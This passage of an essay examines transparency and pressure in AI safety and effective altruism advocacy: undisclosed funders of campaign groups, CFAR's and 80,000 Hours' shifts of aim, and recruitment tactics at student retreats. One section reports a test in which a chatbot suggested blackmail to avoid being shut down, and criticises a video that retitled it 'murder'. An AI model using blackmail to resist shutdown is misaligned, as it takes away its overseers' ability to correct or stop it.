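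The censorship claim is much weaker. Schachtel argues that safety rules would let EA-aligned institutions decide what AI systems may say, but the incorporation and the loan are not evidence of such a plan.

In April, Humans First dropped its progressive wing and became a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. The accusations seem to have contributed significantly. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said in May that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Coefficient Giving, and had separated from the center by the time she joined. She later told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, but wouldn't say how large it was. Both statements can be true, because Coefficient Giving funded the center rather than Humans First.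 It had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024, but nobody has shown that any of this went into the loan, so the Washington Examiner went too far in saying that Humans First's early funding came from Moskovitz's foundation.

Schachtel has an interest of his own. Transformer describes him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI and doesn't name its donors. His readers would want to know this, though it doesn't make his facts wrong.

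Whether Humans First was astroturf depends partly on which people one considers. In the summer, residents and Humans First held a joint protest in New Jersey against a data center, where more than 30 people stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Those who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group except its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, had learned only that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. The protesters' anger about the data center was plainly their own. But a group that calls itself grassroots should tell people like Spaziani where it came from before they work with it, and answering a reporter's question doesn't do that. A sentence on the website and on invitations would be enough. It should stay there after Humans First repays the loan, because repayment won't change who founded the group.

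### Critics' maps of the money

If groups don't explain these connections, their opponents will. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has documented hundreds of organizations that want strict regulation of AI or a pause in its development. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors associated with EA, including Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks cited her work as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but its total includes spending on left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking.

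These maps can show who funded whom, but not that the money created the opinions, since donors tend to look for groups that already agree with them. Sacks's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with how widespread the distrust is. In a 2025 Pew poll, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and most of these people have probably never heard of the groups on the map.

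### OpenAI's standards for AI advocacy

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI published a short set of standards for groups that campaign on AI. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says these groups should be clear about their policy views, "be honest about whom they represent", and avoid "tactics like astroturfing that obscure the real choices" facing policymakers and the public. OpenAI also promises to be open about it if it ever starts giving to super PACs, and says that no outside political group speaks for it. The standards don't ask groups to name their donors, so a dark money group could arguably meet all of them.

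Critics soon accused OpenAI's own associates of falling short. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, the nonprofit behind the influencer campaign about China. Days after OpenAI's post, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running several anonymous accounts on X. One of them, "John Doomer", posed as an extreme opponent of AI and shared a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", according to the newsletter Obsolete. Inventing a frightening opponent is arguably worse than ordinary astroturfing, which invents supporters.

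It is less clear how much of this reflects on OpenAI. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told a reporter by text message that four entities funded him and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with the two men who run Leading the Future, not with him. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages and reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. OpenAI replied that Lehane had no current involvement and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI.

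Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. A gift from the company to Leading the Future should appear in the FEC filings, but Build American AI doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't check the denial there. The denial about the Brockmans is also narrower than it sounds, because they gave to the super PAC that funds the nonprofit. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said that congressional offices also routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. Saying that Brockman donated in a "personal capacity" won't do much to change that while he remains the company's president.

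### Is there a good case for secrecy?

The best argument for keeping donors anonymous is that they may face retaliation. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organization, withhold its membership lists from the state of Alabama, because members whose names had come out had lost jobs and faced threats. An AI company employee might reasonably worry about funding a campaign that their employer opposes. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Trump's allies have also been attacking Anthropic and safety advocates with ties to effective altruism. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have made political donations under their own names, but they may be the people with the least to fear, so their example doesn't show that everyone else is safe.

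But the NAACP was protecting ordinary members, whereas someone who gives a super PAC a million dollars is buying influence over other people's elections. The larger the gift, the stronger the public's claim to know who gave it. Public First Action could accommodate both concerns by giving super PACs only money from donors who agree to be named, and using anonymous gifts for research and education.

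Legality is a weaker defense. Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard", and it is. So Public First Action is no worse than many other groups in Washington, but that doesn't help a Colorado voter who wanted to know who was paying for the ads.

In April, the safety side was less open than Leading the Future about who funds the super PACs. Leading the Future was naming its donors, while Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) that Transformer could find passing money to super PACs. Disclosing would therefore not have meant disclosing alone. Some people would object to that because Leading the Future's network says it has raised $125 million, and the safety side, which already has less money, would fall further behind if naming donors scared some of them away. But Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026),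 a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future has since routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks FEC disclosure rules.

Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's employees objected to his support for the group. They could object only because the first gift had been disclosed. Supporters of donor secrecy could cite this as the kind of pressure they fear. But AI safety groups benefited when he backed out, and they can't easily welcome that while arguing that their own donors should never face the same questions.

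Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer concedes that AI transparency and donor transparency have different purposes, since the first concerns dangerous technology and the second concerns corruption and influence over voters. A group could consistently think the first matters far more. But an AI company could resist safety reporting with the same excuses, that the law doesn't require it and its competitors don't do it, and Public First Action would not accept them.

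## Being open about aims, beliefs and methods

A student may know who pays for a reading course without knowing the organizer's aims, beliefs or methods. The organizer may privately hope that two or three students will leave their degrees to work on AI safety. They may think there is an even chance that AI kills everyone, but have decided not to say so until week six. They may also be working from a script and keeping notes on everyone who comes, without telling the students. Organizers who are open about one of these things aren't necessarily open about the others.

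### Scripts, spreadsheets and the red face test

The most practical advice on methods comes from Chana Messinger's *Transparency for undermining the weird feelings around systematizing community building* (2022), a short post on the EA Forum. Messinger had heard that some EA groups gave fully scripted introductory talks, logged conversations with newcomers in a spreadsheet, and arranged their events to present ideas from least to most strange. A newcomer who found out about these practices might understandably feel managed. Messinger didn't run groups and was surer of some of these reports than others, so the post is poor evidence of how common the practices were.

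Messinger's remedy is to tell people what the organizer is doing and why, and he suggests wording for each case, to be used only if it is true. Before the talk, the organizer explains that the group is one of many around the world that use a standard talk, because it has helpful framings and stops anyone from forgetting the caveats. Before taking notes, the organizer asks permission and says that other organizers will see them, so that the group can avoid being repetitive or annoying. At the early dinners, the organizer says that EA ideas range from the straightforward to the unconventional, and that the group starts with the straightforward ones because they are valuable even to people who reject the rest. If people dislike the impression that only those interested in EA get funding or help, the organizer admits to looking for people who want to work on a particular project, and wishes everyone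 else well with theirs.

The request to take notes is probably the best of these, since the student can refuse. It could still mislead if the spreadsheet also rates how promising each student looks, because a student who agreed to notes that prevent repetition has not agreed to be rated. Organizers should tell students everything the notes are for. It would also be sensible to let students read their own entries, particularly after one-on-one career conversations, where they may discuss money or their doubts.

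The wording about the dinners is weaker because readers learn that stranger ideas are coming but not what they are. Starting with the easy material is acceptable, and physics courses do it too, but a physics student can see from the syllabus on the first day that quantum mechanics comes in the second term. A group could likewise publish its list of topics, including human extinction.

Messinger doesn't think organizers have to make everything explicit. The scripts are meant partly to check whether an organizer passes the "red face test", roughly whether they could say what they are doing without embarrassment. The test is quick and would catch many problems, since few people could comfortably tell a student, "I said there were two places left because it makes people sign up."

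But the result of the test depends on how easily the organizer is embarrassed. An organizer who is sure that AI will kill everyone within five years may not be embarrassed by anything that fills the course, while a shy one may be embarrassed to admit using a harmless script. Good wording also lets people say almost anything without embarrassment, and Messinger lists communication skills among the things organizers need. An organizer can also pass the test by privately deciding that they could tell students about the spreadsheet, and then never tell them.

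It would help to ask how the student would feel if they found out later. *Scattered takes and unsolicited advice*, a list of tips on the EA Forum, warns newcomers that they could realize after two years that they no longer believe any of it, and feel tricked.

Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had proposed a stricter test in December 2016. She wrote in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if people knew the thinking behind it. The false claim about two remaining places fails because it works only on people who believe it. The standard talk passes, and so do the dinners if students would still come after seeing the full list of topics. This test is better because it depends on the student's reaction rather than the organizer's conscience. But it can allow peer pressure, which can work even on people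 who recognize it, and it can rule out a harmless classroom exercise that relies on surprise.

### The Center for Applied Rationality changes its aim

Salamon had a particular reason to offer such a promise. CFAR runs residential workshops on reasoning and decision-making, which cost $3,900 at the time, and people had understood it to be "cause-neutral", meaning that it didn't favor one way of improving the world over another. On December 3, 2016, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR cared about AI safety in particular and would concentrate on people who might affect existential risk, such as AI researchers and effective altruists choosing careers.

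She also said CFAR would not try to spread its own opinions about AI, because making AI safe was a research problem and nobody yet had opinions worth copying. Instead, it would teach people to think better and let them work on the problem themselves.

Readers had trouble working out how much CFAR's mission had changed. One pointed out that the title *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* looked very like "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and another had read it that way. After talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon added a note containing the words "our aim is explicitly AI Safety". She deleted it when a reader objected to the framing, then said so in the discussion under the GreaterWrong copy and posted the old text there. In the comments on Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), she gave the aim as "Rationality for its own sake,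 for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she couldn't yet put it clearly. A reader of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* said it had so much jargon that it would have put them off as a newcomer. CFAR's leaders seem to have had difficulty being open about their aim because they were unsure what it was, not because they were concealing it.

The follow-up on December 12 was clearer. Salamon promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want by their own standards, even if CFAR thought some of it misleading. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers regardless of what those thinkers believed, and let students follow their own values and arguments wherever they led. She also admitted to past mistakes, most notably with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization. She blamed these mainly on poor planning rather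 than deviousness.

A donor who planned to stop giving appreciated the transparency but thought that "transparency alone won't be enough". He worried that staff who all cared most about AI risk would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported their view. Being open about the aim can't remove that temptation, because the aim itself creates it. Another reader wanted a separate organization for AI work, partly so that people who came to learn about reasoning wouldn't suspect a hidden agenda. Salamon liked the idea but guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for both.

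Others suspected that the agenda was old. One commenter who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate, or "at least pretends to be separate", from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an AI safety nonprofit that shared staff and office space with CFAR. Another commenter wondered whether AI safety had been the "endgame all along", now that CFAR had built up a base of people who liked it.

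Several people who agreed with Salamon about AI gave her the opposite advice. They wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral to attract people who would be wary of an explicit focus on AI. This might have been reasonable if CFAR had really stayed neutral. But if its staff had already decided that AI safety came first, presenting CFAR as neutral would have lured people in under false pretenses and failed Salamon's own test. She was right to reject the advice, even though CFAR probably lost some participants and certainly lost some donors by being honest.

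The argument returned in September 2025, when CFAR announced its first full workshops in several years. In a footnote to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon wrote that she had come to think she had put too much effort, at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI, into getting many people to think alike. In the comments, a former employee who had worked there for three years made a much stronger claim, that some staff had agendas, often not made explicit, which they sometimes put ahead of participants' interests. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, and he declined to give details. Salamon denied that CFAR had neglected its duty of care. She said that when she had an agenda relevant to a participant, such as AI safety recruiting, she had generally told them. Outsiders can't settle this, particularly without details, and the two accounts could both be partly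 true, since Salamon said only that she "generally" told participants. A short written statement of aims, given to every participant before they paid, would have reduced this ambiguity.

### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

80,000 Hours made a similar change more openly. For years the organization had given career advice across many causes, from global health to pandemics. In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organization's new work would focus on helping people deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The reasons given were that AGI might arrive by 2030, the risks were significant, and little had been done to reduce them. Older articles on other causes would stay online.

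*80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a response by a self-described young newcomer to the EA Forum, notes that 80,000 Hours might not promote that older material and expected roughly 80% of its new content to be about AGI. The newcomer thought the change might be justified but was wary of "the lack of transparency and input". The complaint about transparency seems wrong, because 80,000 Hours announced the change publicly and gave its reasons. The complaint about input is stronger, because people who had recommended 80,000 Hours to friends as a broad introduction learned of the decision only after it was made. Still, although an organization owes its users clear notice of its aims, it hardly owes them a vote on those aims.

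One commenter on the announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its old approach if AI progress or investment fell below a stated level. Another asked whether it had considered a separate brand for AI careers, so that people wouldn't confuse the older, broader advice with the new focus. Regular readers of the EA Forum knew about the change within days, but a student who finds an old article through a search engine may take 80,000 Hours for a general careers service, so the notice needs to be on the old pages too.

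The two versions of the announcement also differ on timing. On the forum, 80,000 Hours called it plausible that companies would develop AGI "by 2030". A few weeks later, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), published on its own website, changed this to "within the next decade". Both can be true, and the change may just have been cautious editing. But the forum's readers were mostly insiders, while the website is for people choosing careers, and someone wondering whether to finish a four-year degree might decide differently if they expected AGI in five years rather than ten. An organization that believes the shorter estimate should give that estimate in its career advice.

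### Is softening a belief a lie?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, think this sort of softening is widespread and much worse than a matter of tone. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused people in AI safety of hiding how dangerous they thought AI was and how drastic the remedy would have to be.

Leahy and Alfour say they kept hearing people argue that stopping progress toward AGI would be great but isn't feasible, so one should argue for something that is. On this reasoning, anyone who admits to an extreme belief or backs a hopeless proposal will lose credibility on the feasible one, so one should be tactical about what one says while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour answer that hiding beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is itself lying. They thought that many people privately wanted AGI development stopped and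 saw more than a 10% chance of everyone dying otherwise, but publicly emphasized milder views, which left everyone else misinformed about what the field believed.

Their main target was support for responsible scaling policies, under which an AI company commits to adding safeguards or pausing if its models become dangerous enough. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center and had written in favor of such policies, replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to need clearer evidence of danger.

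Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that Leahy and Alfour had attributed beliefs to people who didn't hold them. Many of those people thought that measures short of a full stop could bring the risk below 10%, and Greenblatt himself thought that well-implemented scaling policies, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. He also argued that the effect of a pause would depend on what was paused, since halting the training of larger models might do little good if chips and algorithms kept improving. His point about beliefs is the best reply to Leahy and Alfour, because someone who argues for a moderate policy and thinks it would work isn't softening their view.

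It doesn't answer the whole complaint, though. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team had used language suggesting, without argument, that a pause wasn't worth discussing. Greenblatt partly conceded this, and agreed that withholding true beliefs to stay respectable and gain power was "sketchy".

Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, objected to the word "lying". He argued that most people wouldn't use it for keeping quiet about a belief, and that an accusation of bad faith makes further discussion nearly impossible. The follow-up *On Lies and Liars* responds to readers who said that lies of omission are not lies. One had pointed out that witnesses in court must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if leaving things out already counted as lying. That reader has a point about the word, but leaving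 things out can still deceive people.

A lobbyist who asks a senator to support a reporting rule doesn't have to volunteer an estimate of the chance of extinction. But if the senator asks whether the rule would be enough, and the lobbyist says yes while believing that only a halt would be enough, the lobbyist is lying. The hard cases fall between these two. For example, a reading-course leader who privately expects catastrophe but presents AI safety for ten weeks as an interesting technical field says nothing false, but leaves the students badly mistaken about what their teacher thinks.

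Milder wording can be honest. *EA can sound less weird, if we want it to* (2022) recommends describing serious pandemics as a threat to hundreds of millions of people, because extinction is hard to imagine and may overwhelm people into doing nothing. An organizer can honestly use this description if they think hundreds of millions of deaths would be reason enough to act. If their actual reason is the risk of extinction, they should say that too.

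A former Conjecture employee quoted in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that when people hold back their full beliefs, they make honesty harder for everyone else, but she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong terms. She had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington. She also thought Conjecture's own advocacy lacked openness.

There was some evidence for that last criticism. In October 2023, ControlAI, then an anonymous campaign, hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London showing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The back of the truck carried an attack on responsible scaling. Neyman asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection they had with the campaign. On October 18 its website did not say who ran it, but the site was soon updated to name Andrea Miotti, who also worked at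 Conjecture, as director. One commenter defended anonymous political speech because people may need protection from unfair retaliation. That is true, but anonymity is hard to reconcile with a demand that everyone else state their beliefs in full.

The tactical argument also assumes that frank statements make people stop listening. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told creators in Berkeley in 2026 that he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and that they usually want to hear more. This doesn't prove much, since senators may react differently from strangers in bars and Ladish seems personable. But those who favor softening haven't offered much evidence either. Excessive caution also remains a concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the same newspaper that many people in AI safety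 risk being "too cozy" with the AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Advocates can also mislead by making something sound worse than it was. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, though he could point to a detail in Anthropic's research paper to support the word.

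There is a decent case for the new title. Researchers don't always put their most important result first, and a creator who highlights a more serious one may help viewers. If a drug trial produced many headaches and two deaths, a headline about the deaths would be fair.

But deaths in a drug trial are real, whereas an experiment on a chatbot can involve a killing where the victim and the whole situation are made up. A title that puts "murder" next to the name of an AI system could easily make people think a chatbot had killed someone or tried to. The video may explain the experiment properly, but many people see only the title as they scroll past.

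Spartz is responsible for his misleading title, since he changed it himself to get more views. Greenblatt made a milder complaint about Leahy and Alfour's title, saying that their post never argued that anyone was a coward.

A creator could check a title like this by showing it to a few people who haven't seen the video and asking what they think happened. If they describe a real killing, the title is misleading, whatever the paper contains. Adding "in a test" would correct most of the misunderstanding, though the video would get perhaps a few million fewer views.

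## Avoiding pressure and letting people leave

Even a group that tells students exactly who funds it and what it wants from them can make it hard for them to say no. Organizers and their critics have worried mainly about five kinds of pressure: guilt, urgency, repeated follow-up, isolation among confident believers, and benefits that depend on agreement. They mostly had EA student groups in mind, but many AI safety groups grew out of EA groups, according to *AI safety university organizing*, and they recruit in much the same way.

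Guilt shifts a student's attention from whether a summer of AI safety work would do more good than an internship to whether she is a bad person. Guilt is sometimes appropriate, but it can feel just as strong when the argument behind it is poor.

Pressing people to decide quickly leaves them less time to check what they have been told. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 can honestly say that time is short, but that belief is rarely a reason to demand an answer within days. Repeated follow-up also wears people down. A fourth message usually adds no new argument, but by then people may agree because it is easier than refusing again.

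Isolation is harder to resist because the agreement of everyone present can feel like evidence. A newcomer to a retreat should take it seriously if twenty thoughtful people there each concluded separately that AI was the most important problem. But their agreement is worth little more than one or two opinions if they all took the same course and then persuaded one another. The newcomer usually can't tell which happened, and the people who would have disagreed aren't at the retreat.

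When a benefit depends on agreeing with a view, it gives people a reason to say they believe the view, but not evidence that it is true. They may come to believe it anyway, because repeating a view they doubt is uncomfortable. The benefit is often a circle of friends. By 2022 there was also enough new money available that *EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality* urged prudence about recruitment practices.

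### A retreat after three months

The fullest account of these pressures is *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), by a student called Dave who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group and left the movement. He writes that he took the group's introductory fellowship in his first year and loved it. When it ended, he asked how to get more involved, and the organizers told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people who run groups. He applied to both and got in, and three months after joining he flew to California at someone else's expense.

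He enjoyed the conference, where he had about 30 one-on-one conversations. At the retreat he felt lost. People talked about strange ideas that were new to him, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". He knew that no single conversation should change his mind much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and by the end he believed it. He went home calling himself a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future.

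People at EA events rewarded him socially for saying so. He decided that he had been "duped" only after several months and a second reading of some well-known criticisms of EA. After that, he found that people expected him to justify not prioritizing AI safety, while those who prioritized it never had to explain themselves.

By then Dave had been recruiting others. In the last week of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health, and two chose AI safety despite having no background in AI. He now thinks he should have told the two who chose AI safety that their reasoning looked shaky and helped them improve it. Instead he pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and he didn't follow up with the other three.

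He argues that few newcomers at a retreat disagree with the organizers, because doing so in an unfamiliar place makes them stand out. For five days they hear confident claims about subjects they know little about. They could check these claims only by going to their room to read, but the point of the retreat is to meet people, so they end up trusting what they hear. Checking afterwards is harder than it would have been before, he says, because they now start with a strong impression that clever people believe these things.

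Dave also ran a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and the University of Pennsylvania, and it doesn't fit this argument very well. He thought the social side went fine, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take EA seriously, even though he knew that wasn't supposed to be the goal. So taking people somewhere unfamiliar isn't enough to convert them. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Dave was surrounded by believers at the first retreat, while all the participants at the second were new. If so, organizers could relieve much of the pressure by changing whom they invite, though two retreats are very little evidence.

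Experience at the University of British Columbia is similar. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that a three-day workshop in the Bay Area in May 2024 led them to found the group. Organizers from other universities convinced them there that it was achievable and worth doing. Their own members heard about AI safety on campus, and most didn't come to share the founders' urgency. This surprised one of the founders, who had estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction within a decade. But people who travel to a workshop are probably keener to begin with, and the founders suspected that the shortage of jobs put their members off.

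Workshops like this are still being held. In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026), who attended one run by the MIT and Harvard groups, describes it as one of several that take students with some interest in AI safety and "calibrate their focus by surrounding them with other like-minded people".

Churches have thought about how to avoid pressuring people for longer than AI safety groups have. *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World* (2011), which the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue drew up with the World Council of Churches, calls changing one's religion a decisive step that needs "sufficient time for adequate reflection and preparation". Leaving a degree to work on AI safety is also a decisive step, so retreat organizers could refuse to take applications or career pledges until two weeks after the retreat ends. They could also keep an afternoon free, hand out the best written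 criticism of their views and invite someone who disagrees with them.

Dave admitted that he had written more aggressively than he intended, that his sketch of a typical fellowship was exaggerated, and that he knew other groups only through conversations with organizers at selective American universities. He said that AI safety might really be the most important problem. He also suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence people, since the students who become most involved may have had similar views all along.

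### CEA's reply and other responses

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied in the comments on Dave's post, speaking for herself. She apologized, because Dave had attended one of CEA's summits, and agreed that retreats can go very well or very badly, but disagreed that they work mainly by disabling people's judgment. She thought they give people time to think about large questions that daily life leaves little time for, and let them meet others who have acted on the answers. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt she didn't belong, but she didn't regret them. It had helped to have another community to go back to, one that would argue with her, and she wanted everyone to have that and a safe way to leave.

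McCurdy and Dave can both be right, because a retreat can let people discuss AI risk for five days without giving them time to check whether what they hear is true.

She also said that CEA tries to screen organizers. The most common reason for declining to support a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. Interviewers test for this by raising counterarguments with applicants, but some people still get through who shouldn't.

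The best objection concerned the five-person cohort. One commenter asked whether Dave would also expect people to know climate science before they prioritized climate change. Dave had already argued that a mainstream cause deserves more initial trust, but the commenter thought this was just deference to society at large. Another commenter said that two students out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that it would be more useful to know whether they could explain their reasons in their own words. That is a better test, but Dave doesn't report how the students would have done on it. The other three finished the course unpersuaded, which suggests that it didn't reliably turn students into believers.

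Others hadn't seen what he described. An organizer at the University of Waterloo, whose group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody, suggested that the title should have been about Columbia. Several people said that senior figures in EA had pressed them hard on why they worried about AI, and one thought that the leaders who accepted agreement without questioning it were mostly students. That seems plausible but not very reassuring, because newcomers meet student leaders first.

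Someone who had worked with CFAR compared the retreats to CFAR's workshops, which deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this was risky but acceptable at CFAR because the workshops taught ways of thinking and, in the commenter's experience, never applied them to AI safety. Hearing that retreats used such an atmosphere to promote a particular cause made the commenter much less willing to support university groups.

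Another commenter thought some pressure could be justified. They argued that many people will keep doing normal things unless someone pushes them to take ideas seriously, and that those who change are often grateful and wish they had done it sooner. Others change only because their friends have, which the commenter considered bad for their thinking but possibly good for the world if they do useful work. The commenter found this "messy" and wasn't sure that healthy thinking should always come first.

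This is more candid than most defenses of recruitment, but gratitude is weak evidence. The people who can report it are mainly those who stayed, and someone pushed into a mistaken belief would also be grateful until they discovered the mistake. It is also hard to do useful work in AI safety without good judgment, because well-meant projects can backfire.

Commenters also discussed pay, because Dave thought his own as an organizer had been outrageous. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, advertised $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates, prorated for part-time work. That is $22.50 to $40 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. A commenter from Haverford College remembered the leaders of its one paid club getting $9 or $10 an hour. Another organizer said that being paid had at least doubled the time he gave to his group, so the money wasn't always wasted. But a student who expects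 more funding for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general has a reason to favor AI safety that is unrelated to the arguments for it. Kairos's Pathfinder program now offers AI safety groups money for expenses, plus stipends that graduate students can apply for, according to *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*.

One influential reply was that AI safety should have its own movement, so that EA could return to the open question of how to do good. Student groups have since moved in that direction. A group called "AI safety" at least doesn't pretend to be neutral between causes, but it probably has fewer people who will tell a newcomer that AI is the wrong priority.

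### The people who stayed away

Dave had been drawn in too quickly, but the same methods had driven other people away, as Theo Hawking described a year earlier in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022). One of Hawking's friends liked EA's ideas and had gone into a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, but an introductory talk left her feeling that she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join at all. Another friend raised criticisms in the first session of a fellowship. The organizers thanked him but didn't answer the criticisms, and they spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed. Hawking's own university group had put him off by offering walks with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which reminded him of student religious groups.

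He also objected to the scripted talks and the secret notes on newcomers, which Messinger would later try to make acceptable by disclosing them. The attitude behind them worried him more. One organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

Hawking blamed this partly on measurement. EA groups aimed to produce "highly engaged EAs", who are easy to count. Counting does harm once organizers start working toward the number, because they will then sacrifice things that nobody counts, such as how well the members reason. He imagined two students at a first session. Alice has met plenty of people with world-changing ideas and wants her objections answered. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do with his life. An organizer who needs ten engaged members by summer will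 spend the term with Bob. If every group does the same, the movement fills up with people like Bob, some of whom go on to recruit the next year's students.

A commenter called the story of Alice and Bob "the merest speculation", and it would be easy to invent one in which the skeptic loves EA and the drifter joins another club. Hawking's evidence comes from a handful of friends. A Cambridge organizer added that at a freshers' fair, people at a nearby stall had overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult, out of perhaps two or three thousand passers-by. That is 1 or 2 percent, counting only people who were overheard. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building* (2024), based on a conference talk from early 2023, explains that better evidence is scarce because people who dislike a group tend to leave without filling in its survey.

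James, from the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with nearly all of Hawking's advice but doubted that targets were to blame. He thought most student groups were too small and chaotic to optimize for anything. Their organizers had only a few hours a week and found it easier to spend them with people who already agreed. Funders should count something else if targets are the cause, but if organizers are just tired, they need more help. Dave's case suggests that organizers may also put pressure on themselves. He felt like a failure when his retreat converted nobody, though he doesn't mention any funder setting him a target.

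Hawking's most usable rule is that organizers shouldn't do anything many people would find creepy if they knew about it. He suggests asking a few friends outside EA first, which avoids the main weakness of Messinger's red face test, that it depends on how easily the organizer gets embarrassed. He also says that offering free pizza for coming to a discussion is fine, but that respect and friendship shouldn't depend on whether someone says AI safety is a big deal.

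### CEA's advice to new organizers

CEA published its own advice eleven weeks after Hawking's post, and named the post as one of its influences. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy (2022) told organizers to present their group as an opportunity to make the world better, not as a recruitment drive or a guilt trip. She said their role was to help talented people, not "to evangelize or persuade". She had come to EA through a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer that she called very guilt-trippy. She therefore knew guilt could work, but she considered it a poor tactic in general.

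She also told organizers to accept that some people would leave. If someone stopped coming and the organizer had "reached out a few times", it might be best to let them go, because sales tactics tend to alienate people who are already drifting away. Organizers should still look at who was leaving. If women, ethnic minorities or poorer students were dropping out more than others, they might be leaving for reasons other than the ideas.

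CEA taught this in the opening session of its University Group Accelerator Program, which trained and supported new groups. Much of the wording came from a presentation by the Global Challenges Project. Ninety-seven universities had just applied to the program, so the advice may have reached many new organizers, but it came at the start of term and they may have forgotten it by the end. The advice was meant for new groups, and Columbia's already existed. Dave became president around when CEA published the advice, and he doesn't mention having seen it.

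In the same document, McCurdy recommends that after a broad push at the start of term, organizers give most of their attention to people who are very interested and willing to take significant action, with frequent one-on-one meetings and special sessions. McCurdy's reason is that someone who carefully chooses a whole career may do orders of magnitude more good than someone who redirects a few donations.

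This advice is hard to reconcile with avoiding pressure. An organizer's time, introductions and friendship are benefits, and the advice gives them to the people most willing to act. Students can notice this without being told. Dave did much the same with his cohort, creating pressure without needing to guilt-trip anyone. He helped the two who chose AI safety with their applications, and the other three heard nothing.

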